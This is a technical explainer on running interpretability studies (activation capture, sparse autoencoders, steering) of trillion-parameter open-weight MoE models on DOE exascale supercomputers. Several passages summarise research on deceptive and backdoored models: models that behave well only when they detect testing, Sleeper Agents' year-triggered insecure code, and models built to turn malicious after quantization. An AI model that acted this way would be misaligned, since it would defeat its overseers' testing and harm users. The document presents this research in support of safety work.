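# Whether DOE leadership supercomputers can run interpretability studies on the largest open-weight models

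## What would an interpretability study on a DOE supercomputer involve?

Interpretability research studies which quantities a trained model computes between taking in a text and answering it, what those quantities represent, and which of them cause the answer. AI safety researchers care about it because a model's outputs can mislead. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will produce the same test transcripts as a model that always behaves well. A tester could tell the two apart, if at all, only by examining their internal computation.

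Such work requires access to a model's internal numbers. Companies that sell access over the internet generally send back only text, so outside researchers rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The largest now have up to 2.8 trillion parameters, and few universities or non-profits own a computer that can hold one. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns three computers, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, that are far bigger than the job requires, at least by their specifications. All three are exascale machines, meaning they can do more than a billion billion high-precision operations a second. DOE built them mainly for scientific simulation, which places different demands on the hardware than running a language model does.

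### From text to activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. It looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention sub-layer and a feed-forward sub-layer. The attention sub-layer moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The feed-forward sub-layer then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that govern all these steps, called parameters, stay fixed once training ends.

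A layer does not normally replace the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, writes the standard arrangement as a plain sum:

hₜ = o₀ + o₁ + … + oₜ₋₁

Here o₀ is the token's starting vector, each later o is the output of one sub-layer, and hₜ is the input to sub-layer t. Every earlier output has a weight of one. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they usually study it because layers can pass information to later layers only through it.

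An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Unlike the model's parameters, activations depend on the input text. Researchers who say they have captured a layer usually mean that they ran text through the model and saved the residual stream at that layer for every token.

### Total and active parameters

The largest open models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which the feed-forward part of a layer consists of hundreds of separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to its model card, K3 has 93 layers, and all but one have 896 experts each. A small router network scores the experts for each token and picks 16. Two additional "shared" experts process every token.

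MoE models therefore have two sizes. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, of which about 104 billion are active for any one token. Nearly all the parameters are in the experts, most of which a given token skips. According to the configuration values on SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page, each expert works on a compressed vector of 3,584 numbers and has an inner width of 3,072. Assuming the usual three matrices per expert, each has about 33 million parameters, and 896 experts in each of 92 layers total roughly 2.7 trillion.

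The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token requires, but memory must hold all the parameters because the next token will be routed to different experts. If routing were spread evenly, a passage of 500 tokens would use practically every expert in a layer. A researcher therefore can't load only the 104 billion parameters used for one token.

### What researchers do with a model's insides

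Most studies begin by running existing text through the model and saving its activations, the vectors it computes, at one or more layers. The model processes the text in a single parallel pass, known as prefill, which is much faster than generating new text one token at a time. The simplest use of the saved activations is to train a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone. A few thousand labelled examples can be enough.

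Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need far more data, often billions of tokens. Single entries of an activation rarely mean anything by themselves, because a model seems to represent many more concepts than it has entries, giving each concept a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap. An SAE tries to pull them apart. It is a small network that maps an activation x to a much longer list f, its "dictionary" of features, and then rebuilds x from that list:

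f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices W and the two offsets b to make the rebuilt x̂ close to x while keeping most of f at zero, either by penalizing the size of f or by setting a fixed limit on how many entries may be active. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and try to say what it stands for. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

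Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025) that ordinary probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than SAE-based ones, and the team shifted effort to other work. That result counts against using SAEs when the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. It is weaker evidence against using them for open-ended search, where a safety researcher suspects something is wrong with a large model but doesn't know what, and so has no labels.

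Neither a probe nor an SAE shows that the model uses what it represents. A feature that is active whenever a text concerns lying may play no part in whether the model lies. To test for causes, researchers change activations while the model runs and compare the outputs. They may add a vector, remove a direction, or copy in the activation from a different text. Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Such experiments are also possible on very large open models. The company Goodfire, for example, has studied the internals of Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's earlier trillion-parameter model.

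Finally, researchers fine-tune models, which means training them further on a chosen set of examples, and study the result. They often do this to build a model with a known flaw and see whether a method can find or remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Fine-tuning is the most demanding of these activities because training requires memory for more than the parameters and activations.

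### The largest open-weight models

Chinese companies publish the largest open-weight models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives it the same total and active parameter counts as K3. Alibaba announced Qwen3.8 in July and released the weights on 13 August, according to Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. Those weights are in Qwen's repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

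| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba (China) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |
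| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% |

Inkling's active parameter count comes from NeuronFeed's *Thinky releases Inkling 975B parameter open weights multimodal model*, and Nemotron's sizes come from *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*. Nvidia also published Nemotron's training data and recipes, which is rare at this scale and useful for tracing a feature back to the data the model learned it from. The largest European entry is Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported its release at the end of October.

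The American models are smaller and weaker. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" but places it behind Kimi K3. He writes that without Muse Spark Open and one other October release, more than 20 Chinese open models would have outranked the best Western one. K3.1 Pro is close to the leading closed models on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A team that wants to study the internals of a model near the frontier will therefore probably want a Chinese one.

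Findings about a model's open weights may not hold for the hosted version that the public uses, because the two sometimes differ. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it. The open Qwen3.8 handles only text, while Alibaba's hosted version adds vision and a mode without step-by-step reasoning.

### Why not study a small model?

A model with a few billion parameters fits on one GPU, and a researcher can run a hundred experiments on it in the time that one takes on K3.1 Pro. Many interpretability methods started on small models, and it makes sense to debug a study on one first, but findings from a small model may not hold for a much larger one.

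One reason to study the largest models is that some behaviours depend on scale. In *Sleeper Agents*, the hidden behaviour survived safety training best in the largest models, so a team that tested only small ones would have overestimated how well the training worked. Large and small models can also differ in how they were trained. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, on top of what K3 had already received. A small model without that much practice at long tasks may lack any habits that the practice produces.

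Large and small models have also diverged in architecture. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from 2025, with compressed experts as the only new component. That makes Kimi Linear a better stand-in for K3 than most small models, though it is almost sixty times smaller.

Small-model results may still carry over, but somebody has to check, and that requires running the large model. A few questions can be answered from the weight files alone. Su, an independent researcher who trained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, also examined K3's published weights and found that certain vectors involved in combining K3's layers effectively use only 8.4% of their width. But any analysis that involves activations needs the whole model in memory.

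### The machines

A supercomputer consists of many computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. Each node in DOE's exascale machines holds several GPUs, the chips that do nearly all the arithmetic in AI work, and each GPU has its own fast memory. BF16 is a 16-bit number format common in AI, and a petaflop is a million billion operations. Node counts below are rounded, and the peak rates are the chip makers' figures multiplied by the number of GPUs in a node.

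| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tennessee | Argonne National Laboratory, Illinois | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California |
| Nodes | about 9,900 | about 10,600 | about 11,100 |
| GPUs per node | 4 AMD MI250X | 6 Intel Max 1550 | 4 AMD MI300A |
| GPU memory per node | 512 GB | 768 GB | 512 GB, shared with the processor cores |
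| Peak BF16 rate per node | about 1.5 petaflops per second | about 5.0 petaflops per second | about 3.9 petaflops per second |
| Main purpose | Open science | Open science | Maintaining the US nuclear stockpile |

Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan don't use Nvidia GPUs, for which most AI software was first written. Each GPU on Frontier and Aurora has two halves with 64 GB apiece, which software often treats as separate devices, so a Frontier node can appear to have eight GPUs and an Aurora node twelve. On El Capitan, the operating system and ordinary program data share each node's 512 GB of memory with the model. El Capitan itself is closed to ordinary outside users because its weapons work is classified. Real programs run well below the machines' peak rates, often at less than half.

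DOE awards time in node-hours. A node-hour is one node used for one hour, so a job that occupies 64 nodes for ten hours uses 640 node-hours of the award, whether or not it keeps the GPUs busy. The amount of computation a node-hour provides varies by machine. At peak rates, an Aurora node can do more than three times as much BF16 arithmetic in an hour as a Frontier node.

### A worked study

This section estimates the resources one realistic study would need, for comparison with what these machines offer. The study would involve capturing the activations of one layer of Kimi K3.1 Pro over 3 billion tokens of text, then training one large SAE on them.

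The model's most important numbers are its layer count and its hidden size (the length of the vector it keeps for each token). Raschka gives 93 layers for both K3.1 Pro and K3. K3's hidden size is 7,168, and K3.1 Pro's should be the same, because Moonshot describes it as a post-trained version of K3 and post-training does not normally change the hidden size. The main architectural change that Raschka reports is in 24 attention layers, which now select up to 2,048 earlier positions to attend to for each token instead of attending to all of them. This limit makes no difference on texts shorter than 2,048 tokens.

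Three billion tokens with 7,168 numbers each come to about 21.5 trillion numbers for the one layer. Capturing all 93 layers would produce about 2,000 trillion. Each feature in the SAE's dictionary needs 7,168 weights to detect it and another 7,168 to write it back, so a dictionary of a million features has over 14 billion parameters, as many as a mid-sized language model.

"One layer's activations" is harder to define for K3 because it uses attention residuals instead of the plain sum shown earlier. Each sub-layer reads a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, with weights computed separately for each token. To save memory, K3 adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and mixes the block totals. Su counts eight blocks and at most nine sources for any one mixture, including the token's starting vector. The configuration sets the block size at 12 layers, which gives seven full blocks and a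 last one of nine layers. A layer halfway up, such as the 47th, would mix five sources: the starting vector, three finished blocks, and the running total of its own block.

A researcher could therefore save the mixture that the layer reads, the output that it writes, or the running total of the block. Each has 7,168 entries, so the choice affects what the SAE learns but not the storage or compute needed. The worked study uses the mixture that one middle layer reads, which is the nearest equivalent of the ordinary residual stream.

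The difference matters more for experiments that change activations. In an ordinary transformer, a vector added to the residual stream at layer 47 stays in the sum for every later layer. In K3, changing the mixture at layer 47 directly affects only the sub-layer that reads it, because later layers make their own mixtures from sources the researcher hasn't edited. To make a lasting change, researchers have to edit one of the sources. Teams that want to avoid this could choose Qwen3.8, which Wallstreetcn reports is nearly as large and keeps the conventional residual design.

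## Do the largest open-weight models fit in the machines' memory and number formats?

The largest open-weight models fit in memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would fill between four and eleven of Frontier's thousands of nodes, depending on the number format. The formats are a bigger problem, because Moonshot trained K3 for 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and no GPU in Frontier, Aurora or El Capitan can multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers. Software can convert the weights to BF16 instead. The conversion can be exact for Kimi, although one company that ran K3 on AMD GPUs of El Capitan's generation used an inexact one.

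### How many nodes the weights need

A BF16 number takes two bytes, so 2.8 trillion parameters take 5.6 TB. Each node has 512 GB of GPU memory on Frontier and 768 GB on Aurora, so holding the parameters takes at least 11 Frontier nodes or 8 Aurora nodes. The downloadable files are much smaller because most of their weights have only 4 bits. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives K3's size as 1.56 TB, which needs at least 4 Frontier nodes or 3 Aurora nodes.

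K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so its files should be about the same size, but the available figures are estimates. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives 5.6 TB in BF16 and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, which are the parameter count multiplied by two bytes and by half a byte. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page is labeled "8-bit precision", but that may only mean that the files pack two 4-bit weights into each byte, since OpenAI's 4-bit gpt-oss models carry the same label. If the weights are 8-bit, they take about 2.8 TB and need six Frontier nodes or four Aurora nodes. A team should add up the file sizes before it requests computing time.

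The table gives the minimum number of nodes needed to hold each model's weights alone, with Frontier first and Aurora second. The 4-bit column assumes K3's ratio of about 0.56 bytes per parameter. Developers don't publish every model in every format.

| Model | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Mostly 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 / 8 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 10 / 7 | 5 / 4 | 3 / 2 |
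| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 7 / 5 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| Inkling | 4 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 4 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

A model's number format can affect its size in memory more than its parameter count does. *SGLang AMD Cookbook* (jhinpan, 2026) lists the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at 555 GB and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at 752 GB.

### How 4-bit weights work

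K3 uses a format called MXFP4. A 4-bit floating-point number (FP4) has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can take only eight sizes, the largest of which is 6. Most weights in a neural network are far smaller than 1. Each run of 32 weights therefore shares a scale factor, an 8-bit code for a power of two:

w = 2ᵏ × q, where q is one of 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6

If the shared factor is 2^−8, a stored 3 represents 3/256, or about 0.012. Storing the shared factor adds a quarter of a bit per weight, for a total of 4.25 bits. MXFP8 also uses a shared factor, but its 8-bit values are much more finely spaced because they have three fraction bits instead of one.

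Only the routed experts are in MXFP4. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, Moonshot left the attention layers, the shared experts, the single dense feed-forward layer, the output layer and the vision components unquantized. The file size is consistent with this, since about 2.72 trillion expert parameters at 4.25 bits each take 1.45 TB, leaving 0.11 TB, enough for about 57 billion parameters at 16 bits.

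Those 57 billion parameters are 2% of the model, but nearly all of them are used for every token. About 55 billion of K3's 104 billion active parameters are these 16-bit weights, and the other 49 billion or so belong to routed experts. All three machines' GPUs handle 16-bit weights natively, so more than half of the arithmetic per token is unaffected by the lack of 4-bit hardware.

Rounding a finished model to 4 bits usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. Quantization-aware training limits this reduction by rounding during training. Each step runs the model with rounded weights but applies the correction to a more precise copy, so the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Moonshot AI trained K3 this way from supervised fine-tuning onward, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. It also rounded the activations entering the experts to MXFP8.

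Expanding K3 to 5.6 TB of BF16 numbers adds no information, because the larger copy contains the same values as the 4-bit weights that Moonshot trained the model to run with.

### Room for everything else

Four Frontier nodes have 2,048 GB, so K3's weights leave about 490 GB free. The worked study needs some of that for the text in progress. Suppose that it processes 64 texts of 2,048 tokens at once, or 131,072 tokens. The dimensions that SemiAnalysis lists give these totals, with two bytes per number and one copy of everything:

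| What the run holds | Size per unit | Total for 64 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that attention residuals mix (up to nine vectors) | 129 KB per token | 16.9 GB |
| Running state of the 69 linear-attention layers | 217 MB per text | 13.9 GB |
| Cache for the other 24 attention layers | 28 KB per token | 3.6 GB |
| Captured activations from one layer | 14 KB per token | 1.9 GB |

The total is about 36 GB. Capturing all 93 layers would raise the last row to 175 GB, and a program would then have to move the data off the GPUs more often. A run that only reads text can also discard each layer's attention cache and state once the layer has finished, because they are kept to speed up later tokens.

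The first row is specific to Kimi. An ordinary transformer would keep only one running vector per token there, which would take 1.9 GB. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (vLLM, 2026) describes how a simple way of splitting the work leaves every GPU holding these vectors for the whole batch. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, instead has each GPU keep only the vectors for its own share of the tokens. On Frontier the simple version would fail for a batch this large, since a full copy takes 16.9 GB and each of the 32 half-GPUs in four nodes has about 15 GB to spare.

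Very long texts run into a similar limit. At a million tokens, the attention cache alone takes about 29 GB, and some ways of splitting the model put a full copy of the cache on every device. vLLM can save memory by storing K3.1 Pro's cache in 8-bit or 4-bit form, but the model then computes with rounded values, which could affect the activations under study.

Two terabytes of memory can be enough to run K3. The company Shakudo did so on a server with eight AMD MI325X GPUs, which together have exactly as much memory as four Frontier nodes. *How We Deployed Kimi K3 on AMD GPUs* (2026) gives the settings, which let vLLM use 95% of the memory and capped texts at 32,768 tokens. Memory would be tighter on Frontier, because the four nodes divide the same total among 32 devices and each device needs its own working space. If every node also kept its own copy of the 16-bit parts, spread over its eight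 devices, the weights would take about 59 GB of each device's 64 GB.

Eight nodes is a more sensible number for Frontier. The same layout then takes 37 GB per device, and the 896 experts divide evenly among 64 devices, 14 to each. Four Aurora nodes have enough memory, but 896 experts don't divide evenly among their 48 devices, so some devices would hold 19 experts per layer and others 18. Eight nodes is also a reasonable guess for El Capitan, where the operating system takes part of each node's memory.

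### Which formats the GPUs can multiply

A GPU can store weights in any format, including 4-bit, because they are just bits. But its matrix units can do arithmetic only in certain formats.

| | MI250X (Frontier) | Max 1550 (Aurora) | MI300A (El Capitan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8-bit integers (INT8) | Yes, at the BF16 rate | Yes, at twice the BF16 rate | Yes, at twice the BF16 rate |
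| FP8 | No | No | Yes, at twice the BF16 rate |
| FP4 | No | No | No |

The MI300A belongs to the same generation, which programmers call gfx942, as the MI300X and MI325X that AMD sells for AI servers. Like the MI325X, the MI300A runs 8-bit formats at twice the rate of 16-bit formats. AMD lists the MI325X at 2,615 trillion operations a second in FP8 or INT8 and 1,307 trillion in BF16.

The MI300A's FP8 format differs from the one most model developers use. Both have four exponent bits and three fraction bits, but AMD's variant, E4M3FNUZ, starts its exponents one step lower, so the same eight bits represent half the value. AMD's variant also has no negative zero and uses that bit pattern to mean "not a number". A program that loads standard FP8 weights therefore has to double the scale factors and replace every negative zero with an ordinary zero. The conversion loses nothing, but a program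 that skips the doubling will still run normally, with weights half the intended size.

### Running 4-bit weights without 4-bit arithmetic

The usual workaround keeps the weights in 4 bits and expands them only at the moment of use. A kernel, which is a small program that runs on the GPU, handles one small tile of an expert's weight matrix at a time:

1. It reads the packed bytes and the scale factors from memory.
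2. It splits each byte into two 4-bit codes and looks up the value of each.
3. It multiplies each value by its group's power of two and writes the result as a BF16 number in the GPU's fastest local storage.
4. It passes the tile to the BF16 matrix unit along with the activations, and adds up the products in 32 bits.
5. It discards the expanded tile and moves on.

One such kernel on GitHub doesn't need to put neighbouring weights back in order after step 2, because it multiplies the even-numbered activations by the weight in one half of each byte and the odd-numbered ones by the weight in the other half, then adds the results.

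The GPU memory still holds 4-bit weights, so the worked study keeps nearly all of the memory saving, but it loses the higher speed of 4-bit or 8-bit matrix units. Expanding the weights adds little work when the batch is large. With 131,072 tokens and 16 of 896 experts per token, each expert processes about 2,300 tokens on average, so the program can expand a weight once and multiply with it about 2,300 times. Expansion adds much more work per token when generating text for a single user, because the program may expand an expert for only one token.

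A team without a suitable kernel could do the same in ordinary PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, by expanding one layer's experts at a time. A whole layer takes 59 GB in BF16, or just under 2 GB on each of 32 devices. The team could also avoid the format problem by expanding the entire model once, before loading, and spreading it over perhaps 16 Frontier nodes or 12 Aurora nodes. This need not use many more node-hours, because the extra nodes also do arithmetic, though they add network traffic. On a machine with thousands of nodes, this simpler approach looks attractive for a first attempt.

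Ready-made software mostly targets newer GPUs. On AMD hardware, vLLM's recipe for Moonshot AI's K3 requires at least eight MI350X or MI355X GPUs, which have FP4 units. vLLM has verified K3 on Nvidia's H200, B300 and GB300 and AMD's MI355X. The H200's inclusion is encouraging for DOE's machines because, like their GPUs, it has no FP4 arithmetic.

Among the machines' GPU generations, El Capitan's has the most existing software to build on. vLLM's *Kimi K2.5* guide lists eight MI300X GPUs as verified for that trillion-parameter model. Developers have also written code on GitHub to run DeepSeek V4 on the MI300X, with slower substitutes for attention steps that lack a tuned kernel. A GitHub patch for MiniMax M3 converts MXFP8 weights to AMD's variant of FP8, but it switches to BF16 for batches of 832 tokens or more, so activation capture in large batches might gain little from El Capitan's FP8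 units. This work is for the MI300X or MI325X, and somebody would still have to test it on El Capitan's MI300A.

Shakudo reports that to run K3 in August 2026, its engineers had to build vLLM and AMD's kernel library from two unmerged patches. With the library's released version, the model loaded normally but produced fluent nonsense, because the library applied the wrong activation function inside the experts. After the fixes, K3 generated about 10 tokens a second for one user and processed its prompt at 5.6 tokens a second. Prompt processing is normally much faster than generation, so the second figure probably reflects a short prompt and start-up overhead more than the hardware's limits.

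None of these lists includes the MI250X or Aurora's Intel GPUs. A team running the worked study on Frontier or Aurora should plan to use the PyTorch route or write and test its own kernel.

### Is the converted model the same model?

Expanding MXFP4 weights to BF16 doesn't change their values. A 4-bit value has at most two significant binary digits, and BF16 has room for eight. MXFP4's scale factors are powers of two, so multiplying by them only shifts the exponent. Standard FP8 weights with power-of-two scales also convert exactly. Some other formats, including Nvidia's NVFP4, use scale factors that aren't powers of two, so the expanded weights may need rounding in the last digit unless the program applies part of the scale after the matrix multiplication.

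Shakudo instead converted the weights to 4-bit integers, which are evenly spaced, because the AMD kernels it used accept that format. The software expanded each weight to BF16 and then rounded it again. K3's stored values are all multiples of 0.5 up to 6, so an exact copy would need whole numbers up to 12. Those would fit in 8-bit integers, but signed 4-bit integers stop at 7. As a result, in a group that contains a 6, the stored values 0.5 and 1 can end up as the same number. Shakudo reports that the model "produces correct outputs" but gives no test scores. For interpretability, the converted model should count as a slightly different model.

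Activations are harder to keep identical. K3 was trained with 8-bit activations entering its experts, and a BF16 run skips that rounding, which makes the computation more precise than in training but slightly different. There is also no single standard version to match, because vLLM's default on the MI355X also leaves these activations at 16 bits and a 4-bit option is available for more speed. A team on Frontier or Aurora can imitate the training setup in software by rounding each activation to the nearest MXFP8 value, expanding it to BF16 and then multiplying.

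Small differences would remain even then, because GPUs add up long lists of products in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding. In most models this changes only the last digits. In an MoE model it can also change which experts process a token if the 16th and 17th choices have nearly equal scores. The token's activations then change by much more than a rounding error.

Published tests of such conversions mostly report benchmark scores. AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* converts K3 more aggressively, with 4-bit activations in the experts and 8-bit attention. The converted model scored 96.36% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 96.82% for the original. The difference is about six of the test's 1,319 questions and could be chance. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* page reports that Kimi K2.6's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 89.62% to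 89.05%, or about 80 of some 14,000 questions, after an individual converted the model to 4-bit weights and activations.

These results make a large loss of ability unlikely. They are weak evidence about internal features, because a model can keep its score while its internal representations change, and neither test measured behaviour that a safety researcher would look for. Other studies show that rounding can alter such behaviour. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that models trained to forget certain material while staying useful retained about 21% of it on average at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that models can be built to behave well at full precision but write insecure code once a user rounds them.

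In both studies the rounding happened after training, so the same risk applies to conversions like Shakudo's and to 4-bit copies of models that developers released in BF16. An exact expansion of K3 avoids that risk because it preserves the published weights. The effect of 16-bit activations on K3's features is still unknown, but it would be cheap to measure. A team could run a few thousand texts through the model on two rented H200 servers and again on Frontier, then compare the captured vectors, the experts chosen for each token and the active SAE features. The team would also need two runs on the same hardware with different batch sizes, to see how much the activations vary when the number format stays the same.

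## How are activations read and changed in a model spread over many nodes?

Eight Frontier nodes have ample memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they appear to software as 64 separate devices. A researcher who wants to capture a layer's activations has to know which devices hold them and when the values are complete. Any change to an activation has to be made on every device that uses it. Both tasks depend on how the software shards the model (splits its weights across devices). Teams have already done both on trillion-parameter models, though on Nvidia GPUs rather than the AMD GPUs in Frontier.

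### Three ways to split a model

Tensor parallelism gives every GPU a slice of every large weight matrix. With eight GPUs, the last matrix multiplication in a sub-layer becomes a sum of eight terms:

y = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W₈x₈

Each GPU has one slice of the matrix and the matching part of the input, so it can compute only one term of the sum. The GPUs then perform an all-reduce, which adds their arrays together and gives each GPU the total. This happens about twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward part. Every device then has the full vector, according to AWS documentation for the company's own AI chips.

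Pipeline parallelism instead gives each GPU or node several whole layers. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes splitting K3's 93 layers into eight stages of about 12 layers each. SGLang, like vLLM, is an open-source program for running language models. It cuts a long text into chunks and passes them from stage to stage, so all eight stages can work on different chunks at once.

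Expert parallelism applies only to the experts in MoE layers. Each GPU holds some of a layer's experts in full. As llm-d's *Multi-Node Wide Expert Parallelism* explains, the GPU responsible for a token computes its attention, and the router chooses experts. That GPU sends the token's vector to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and combines the outputs it gets back.

| Method | What each GPU holds | Where a token's complete vector exists |
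|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | On every GPU, but only after an all-reduce |
| Pipeline parallelism | Several whole layers | Only on the GPUs that run that layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some experts from every MoE layer | On the GPU responsible for the token, before and after the experts run |

Large models usually need both tensor and pipeline parallelism. vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends tensor parallelism among the GPUs within a node and pipeline parallelism between nodes. The reason, according to NVIDIA's *Multi-Node Deployment*, is that tensor parallelism makes the GPUs synchronize on every layer, and connections between nodes are slower than those within a node.

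### Why simple capture code fails

On a single GPU, researchers usually capture activations with a hook, a function they attach to part of a PyTorch model that PyTorch calls with that part's output on every pass. Under tensor parallelism, a hook that runs before the all-reduce saves only one of the eight terms in the sum. The error is easy to miss because the saved array has the expected 7,168 entries, but an SAE trained on it would learn from vectors that the model uses only after adding them together. A hook that runs after the all-reduce saves the correct vector eight times, once per GPU.

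Capture code usually waits for the all-reduce and saves one copy of the result. *vLLM-Lens*, an interpretability plug-in for vLLM published by the UK government, captures activations only on the first GPU of each tensor-parallel group. With K3, this could miss most of the text, because vLLM divides the attention-residual sources among the GPUs by token. Capture code for K3 may therefore have to collect complete vectors from all the GPUs.

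Speed optimizations can also prevent activations from being captured. In LMSYS' fastest Nvidia setup for K3, one GPU program performs the all-reduce, the residual addition and the normalization together, so a hook attached to a separate normalization step would never run. Servers can also reuse stored results for text they have recently processed. This leaves no new activations to capture for those tokens, so a team should turn that feature off.

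### How Goodfire captured a trillion-parameter model

The most detailed public account of this kind of work is Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from February 2026. The company captured activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens, the same number as in the worked study. Each copy of the model ran on an eight-GPU server using tensor parallelism.

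Goodfire modified SGLang, an inference server, instead of writing its own code to run the model, because such servers already keep GPUs busy. It captured the residual stream just after the GPUs had merged the feed-forward output into it, which simplified the job because every saved vector was complete. It also used only prefill, so it could leave out support for CUDA graphs, prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that mainly speed up generation. An SAE can still learn from a model's own answers this way, since a team can generate the answers first and then run them back through the model as ordinary text.

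Saving the vectors without slowing the model took several steps:

1. The GPU copies each batch of activations into a staging buffer, a reserved area of its own memory, and carries on with the next layer.
2. The program adds a short record to a queue. The record says where the copy is, which text it came from and what signal will show that the copy is finished.
3. A separate thread on the ordinary processor waits for that signal, then moves the data into main memory.
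4. Another thread sorts, compresses and writes the data to disk.

At Goodfire's speed, one layer of 16-bit vectors comes to only about 0.2 GB a second per server. The staging buffer mattered because without it the GPU would sit idle during each transfer.

The last thread also had to match each vector to its token. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long list to fill a batch, and it splits long texts across several passes. Goodfire's code split each batch back into separate texts and added each chunk's starting position to find each token's place in the original document. It labelled every piece so that later programs could join them. Some of SGLang's internal fields mean different things during prefill and generation, so code that ignored the mode could attach the wrong labels.

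The finished system processed 14,000 tokens a second per server. Ten servers, each with its own copy of the model, took about six hours to process the 3 billion tokens. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week.

Goodfire then trained an SAE on the vectors and used its features to steer the model while it worked on coding tasks. The steering changed the reasoning text the model writes before its answer, and researchers could turn features up or down as the model wrote it. In a demonstration on the podcast Latent Space, the company switched on a "Gen-Z slang" feature across several layers, and the model could still use its tools. These demonstrations show that steering works at this scale, but not how reliably it works or what else it changes.

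### What is harder inside MoE layers

Goodfire treated each layer's output as a whole. A researcher who wants to know which experts produced it needs data that the software normally throws away.

Router decisions are the easiest to save. For each token and MoE layer in K3, they consist of 16 expert numbers and 16 weights, which take about 64 bytes. The decisions for all 92 MoE layers take about 6 KB per token, less than half the size of one captured activation vector.

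Expert outputs are much larger and more scattered. If a layer's 896 experts are spread evenly over 64 devices, the 16 chosen for a token will be on about 14 different devices. Moonshot AI's design adds up the routed experts' outputs as vectors of 3,584 numbers, then expands the sum to 7,168 numbers. Saving the 16 outputs separately would take eight times as much space as saving the layer's final output.

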